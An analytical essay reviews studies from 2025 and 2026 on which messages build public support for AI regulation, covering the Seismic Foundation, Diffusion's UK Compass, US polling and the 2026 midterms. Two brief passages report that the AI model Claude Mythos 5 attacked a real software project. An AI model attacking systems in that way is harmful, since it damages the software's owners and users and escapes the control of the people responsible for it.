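Suppose a campaign group wants stricter rules on AI and can afford one advertisement. It could accuse company owners who dismissed 200 people, warn of machines that nobody can switch off, or simply show a family that has lost an income. Several organisations have tested messages like these since 2025, and most of them want more regulation or advise politicians who do. Some measured how persuasive people found a message, and others measured which policy or party people preferred, so their results are not directly comparable.

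### Jobs and children against extinction

In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI's risks, showed 18 short messages to 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, which used three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw four messages at a time, 15 times over, and picked the most and the least compelling. A message scored zero if people picked it as most and least compelling about equally often.

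Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk came last overall. Extinction is the extreme version of the story of AI as a self-interested agent, and inequality is the theme closest to the story of AI as a tool of elites, so both did worse than plainer messages about harm to ordinary families.

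Some age groups responded differently. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, and existential risk ranked fourth of six themes among those aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen message can distort a result. One message, about AI that was "a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt what was real, lowered the score for the whole mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero.

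This method scores messages only relative to one another. A message could persuade three people in ten to sign a petition and still come last if the others persuaded four. The researchers did not ask anyone to sign a real petition, and they had no control group that saw no messages. Their focus groups also raise doubts about the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to jobs with politics, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

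Trippenbach and colleagues have mixed interests in the result. They say warnings of extinction moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want those warnings to fail. But they also recommend building a movement around everyday harms, and they chose the messages that support this advice. Their partners were the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. In its online summary, *From catastrophic to concrete*, the think tank says that their strategy "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change", but a ranking of 18 messages cannot establish that.

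In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. About 60 percent worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. Only 33 percent thought AI developers had the public's interests and safety in mind, while 42 percent thought they did not. Yet people considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment.

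Internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction warnings of 2023. They rose in late August 2025, after news coverage of a teenager's suicide and a lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues see this as evidence that people respond to harms they can imagine in their own families, but acknowledge that search data are volatile and may not predict lasting political action.

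### Five messages in Britain

For *UK Compass*, a larger British study reported in 2026 by the research groups Diffusion and CPS Insights, YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults in November and December 2025. Respondents listened to five recorded messages in random order. During each message, they moved a slider that ran from 0 to 100 and started at 50 to show how persuasive they found each moment, and afterwards they rated the message as a whole.

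| Message | Proposal | Slider after 10 seconds | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | AI companies must get consent and pay before using people's work | 61.8 | 75.4 |
| Independent regulator | Legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems | 61.4 | 72.7 |
| Workers | Workers and unions get a say in how employers use AI | 61.9 | 72.2 |
| Long-term risk | Safeguards now to keep AI under human control | 53.9 | Above 67.1 |
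| Innovation and growth | A flexible approach with clear, risk-based rules | 62.5 | 67.1 |

Diffusion concludes that the best messages named a specific actor, a concrete consequence and a clear remedy. The copyright message blamed American technology firms led by billionaires. When the speaker said "that's not progress; it's robbery", the average score rose by 11.6 points in eight seconds. Support for the regulator rose by 11 to 18 points in every group of respondents as the speaker described its powers. The innovation message, which blamed nobody, had the best start and the worst final rating.

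However, Diffusion did not vary the actor, the consequence and the remedy separately. The five messages also differed in subject and tone, and people may care more about fair pay for artists than about economic growth. According to Diffusion, in every message except the one on innovation, the speaker appeals to shared values, names a villain and offers a better future. The long-term message therefore followed this pattern too, yet its slider score was the lowest at both the start and the end. This suggests that the subject mattered as well as the structure, as the Seismic Foundation also found.

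Slider scores can be hard to interpret. When the speaker in the workers' message said that global corporations wanted to replace British workers and pocket the profits, two groups' scores fell below 50. Diffusion takes this to mean that people disliked what the corporations were doing, not the message. But when the average score fell to 49.7 after the long-term message, it infers that people were starting to disagree. Either explanation could apply to either drop.

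The long-term message did better once people had time to think. Diffusion uses the name "Alarmed Populists" for the fifth of the public who are most worried about AI and trust the government least. They gave the long-term message 77 afterwards, close to the 79 they gave the regulator. In focus groups in April 2026, some participants dismissed the danger. One said you could "pull the plug out and it's gone", and another called such warnings "scaremongering". The groups met three months before Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, so people might respond differently now.

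Diffusion came closest to testing Marta's story against Joe's in a separate pair of questions, each of which set an argument for regulation against an argument for innovation. The argument for regulation was about wealth in one question and AI takeover in the other. Respondents clearly favored regulation in both, and the takeover argument did slightly better than the wealth argument among the most populist groups. People who distrust elites may therefore still be open to Joe's story, even if the long-term message was poorly received at first.

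In an experiment within the survey, Diffusion randomly assigned people to a neutral question about regulation, one that stressed Britain's dependence on American technology, or one that stressed competition with China. The American version raised support for regulation by 10 points and the Chinese version by 2. With around 900 people per group, the 10-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 2-point rise could easily be. Naming a powerful outsider can therefore increase support for regulation, at least when the outsider is American and the audience is British.

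### A rigged economy and a public stake in AI

American polling also suggests that many people are receptive to Marta's story. Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests messages for Democrats, argues in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* that voters see AI as one more way for a rigged system to work against them. Of the 6,265 Americans it surveyed in December 2025, 64 percent said things are "rigged for the elite", and 26 percent said they are mostly fair. Among Kamala Harris voters, 88 percent chose "rigged", compared with 41 percent of Trump voters. The question did not mention AI, so the 64 percent do not necessarily hold the elite-control view of AI.

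On 10 March 2026 Blue Rose Research asked another 2,716 people whether they trust leaders in government and the technology industry when they make two claims about AI. When the leaders say AI will increase productivity in a way that benefits everyone, 36 percent trust them and 56 percent don't. When they say AI will not cause widespread job losses, 26 percent trust them and 67 percent don't. The poll did not test whether hearing these reassurances changes anyone's opinion, and it asked about both groups of leaders together, so some respondents may distrust only one.

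The next day, 58 percent of 6,594 respondents said the government should prioritize helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits companies' profits. Only 20 percent preferred incentives for companies to keep innovating, an option that was hard to like because its wording included the possibility that companies would profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Respondents also preferred new jobs to direct payments, by 54 percent to 17 percent. Here they were closer to Josh Hawley, who opposes a basic income, than to people who would compensate workers with cash.

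Blue Rose Research also tested more than 1,000 short political videos and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. In its example, the speaker warns that "mega-corporations" will fire everyone and keep the profits, then promises a guaranteed job, free healthcare and protection from losing one's home, at the expense of billionaires and corporations that profit from AI. Such a video might win votes because of its villain or its promises. The firm measured support for a party, and a viewer could decide to vote Democratic without supporting any particular rule on AI.

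InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll by the research firm Verasight in which nearly seven in ten Americans supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund. When the question named Bernie Sanders as a backer, support was 64 percent. His name seems to have lowered support by only about five points, which suggests that most supporters were not just following a politician they liked.

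Even more people supported rules that would address Joe's fear. Eighty-nine percent wanted companies to disclose their internal safety tests, and 81 percent wanted the government to be able to block systems that are too risky. Taking half of a company's stock is much more drastic than publishing test results, so the difference in support does not show that people fear AI more than they fear its owners. Support for all three proposals might fall once opponents campaigned against them.

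### Perceived risk, distrust and trust in government

If distrust of companies were the main reason people want rules, campaigners could concentrate on the companies' behaviour. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is the main reason in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, using a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. Two of the researchers work at the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI and other possible minds. The survey measured support for slowing AI development and for banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI.

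The table shows how much support differs between people who are one standard deviation apart on one attitude but alike on the other three and on characteristics such as age, gender and politics. These differences in support are also in standard deviations.

| Higher by one standard deviation | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
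| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (not reliable) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk is by far the best predictor of support for regulation. Distrust of AI companies also predicts support for both a slowdown and bans. But once the researchers take perceived risk into account, people who distrust the companies are somewhat more likely to want a slowdown and no more likely to want bans. One explanation is that they also consider AI more dangerous, and support bans for that reason. The choice of bans may matter too, since all three apply to superhuman or sentient machines, which worry Joe more than Marta. Distrust of companies might predict support for a tax on AI profits much better.

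On its own, trust in government was almost unrelated to support for either policy. People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies, and trust in companies goes with less support for regulation. When Bullock and colleagues compared people with similar trust in companies and in the technology, those with more trust in government were more likely to support stricter rules. Their measure of trust in government included whether people think governments can regulate AI effectively, and people who doubt this have less reason to want regulation.

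Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Here too, people who thought AI riskier agreed more strongly that it requires regulation, as did those who knew more about it. But trust in technology firms and in government made no reliable difference, perhaps because the question was so general. A person who trusts OpenAI can accept that AI needs some rules and still oppose a slowdown.

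Lundgren and Tallberg also had people choose between pairs of invented proposals with randomly varied features. People chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Their preference for government control over self-regulation by companies was about a quarter as large. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and people across the seven countries had no clear preference between the two when the proposals concerned AI in the workplace. That would surprise Marta, because the workplace is where she would least want owners to regulate themselves.

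These correlations do not show that campaigners would win support for regulation by making AI seem riskier, because people who already want AI banned may describe it as dangerous for that reason. In the experiment by Pauketat and colleagues on the office assistant Corion, a description of an independent system made AI seem more harmful without reliably raising support for a ban. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments made extinction seem more plausible, but that does not show that readers wanted new laws.

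### Whether a villain narrows the remedies

Many campaigners want a story with a villain. Diffusion recommends blaming "a handful of US tech billionaires" and never presenting AI itself as the one acting. It argues that people can't see how things could have gone differently unless they know who made the choices. Naming a company also gives people someone to make demands of.

A villain can also unite people who agree on little else. In *UK Compass*, 63.5 percent of respondents wanted to "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires", while 27.1 percent preferred to support business and engineers to drive growth. Reining in billionaires appealed to 90 percent of people who intended to vote Green and 55 percent of those who intended to vote for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. Diffusion recommends this message for AI regulation, but the question was about billionaires in general. Someone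 who wants to tax billionaires more may have no opinion on whether a regulator should inspect AI models.

The FrameWorks Institute would share the objection that people who blame a few greedy men may look only for ways to punish them. Changing the insurance company's owners would not by itself correct its AI system. Diffusion warns instead that Alarmed Populists might move from "regulate it" to "ban it" if no protection arrives, which would drive away people who want AI's benefits as well as safeguards. It also advises politicians to talk mostly about what Britain could build and to mention the billionaires sparingly, to avoid an unnecessary fight with the United States.

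A villain can also bring unwanted associations. The workers' message opened with a patriotic appeal, and several focus group participants thought it belonged to the nationalist right. An employment lawyer suggested keeping the substance but replacing the flag with people in call centres, hospitals and warehouses.

The Verasight poll gives some reason to doubt that blaming companies narrows the range of remedies people consider. Majorities supported the public fund, the disclosure of safety tests and the power to block risky systems, so many respondents must have wanted both to share the owners' wealth and to control their AI systems. But Verasight did not tell some respondents a story about greedy owners and others a different story, and none of these studies tested whether a villain changes that range.

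Stories without a villain can also narrow the remedies. Messages about children were among the most effective in the Seismic Foundation's test, but Trippenbach and colleagues fear that such messages will lead legislators to settle for age limits on chatbots. Diffusion warns that if children's safety becomes the only acceptable reason to regulate AI, politicians will neglect workers' rights, copyright and corporate accountability.

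Trippenbach and colleagues hope for a better outcome, in which anger over harm to children leads to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which could also reduce the risk of a takeover. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy, but say that the same will not happen automatically with AI. Much depends on how legislators write the law. An age check would not have stopped Mythos 5's attack on a software project, but compulsory testing might reveal such behaviour before a company releases a model.

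### From support to votes

People can support a rule without caring much about it. In Britain, 85 percent of people told YouGov that the country needs stronger laws to make AI safe, but Diffusion acknowledges that AI is not a priority for voters in its own right. In the United States, Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the past year.

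People who support regulation may be more willing to act than those who oppose it. In *UK Compass*, 57 percent of Alarmed Populists had signed a petition in the past year. Among "Market Optimists", the only group that leaned towards industry, 45 percent had done none of the political activities listed. The petitions could have been about any issue, so these figures do not show that a message about AI would make people sign one or vote.

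Democrats tested such messages on a large scale in the November 2026 midterm elections. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the big technology companies, reports in *The AI Election* (2026) that Democrats and their allies ran only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. In 2026 it counted advertisements about AI or the accountability of technology companies in 136 races, costing some $60 million. Most linked the companies to the cost of living or to corruption, and only some warned of AI's dangers. This was Marta's story, with electricity bills in place of jobs. Campaigns usually test a message before spending heavily on it, so the wide use of this one suggests that it did well in private polls, though not that it won votes.

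Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms, and opposition to data centres helped shape key races, according to Chow (2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Sean Spicer, a former White House press secretary under Donald Trump, thinks his side lost the debate (Spicer 2026, *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*). Annie Andrews won a Senate seat in South Carolina after calling her opponent "Data Center Darline". In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted after accusing him of giving $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that wants AI regulation, had also advertised against Husted (Gold 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*).

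The statistics behind such claims are weaker than the anecdotes. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication (87 percent) were "AI boosters", judging by their votes and public statements. But it does not give the share of boosters among Republicans who won similar seats. If that share was also 87 percent, being a booster made no visible difference to who lost.

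Other explanations fit the results at least as well. Democrats also spent $100 million on advertisements about Republicans' healthcare positions. *Democratic healthcare ad blitz helped sink GOP Senate candidates* (Lim, 2026) describes this spending as consequential in battleground states. Stan notes that most Republicans backed by either of the AI industry's rival networks lost, even though one of those networks wants stronger safeguards, as one would expect if voters were punishing the party more than its AI policies. Changing position did not reliably help either. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, but the Republican in Texas lost and the Democrat in Pennsylvania won.

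As a more focused test, Tomorrow Together spent $4 million attacking four House Republicans who had voted in 2025 for a budget bill that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years. Before the election, majorities in all four districts told the group's pollster that candidates' positions on AI mattered to their vote, according to *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026). At least two of the four, Derrick Van Orden and Rob Bresnahan, lost. But the group had picked competitive seats in a good year for Democrats, so some of its targets would probably have lost anyway.

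A poll after the election suggests that AI decided very few votes. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that when the Republican firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their choice, AI came last, at 1 percent. This is consistent with the earlier poll, because a voter can say that many issues matter and still choose a candidate because of prices. An advertisement about data centres could also have influenced people who would name the cost of living as their reason. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

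Voters were much more decisive when they voted directly on data centres. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local votes, passing 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and defeating 13 that would have helped companies build them. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. Most people who oppose a data centre mention electricity or water, though some participants in Cygnal's focus groups wondered whether the buildings would be used to spy on them. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, told Mills's colleagues at a Newsweek event that voters were not angry about any one thing AI was doing, but felt that the world was "less and less in their control", a complaint that both Marta and Joe could have made.
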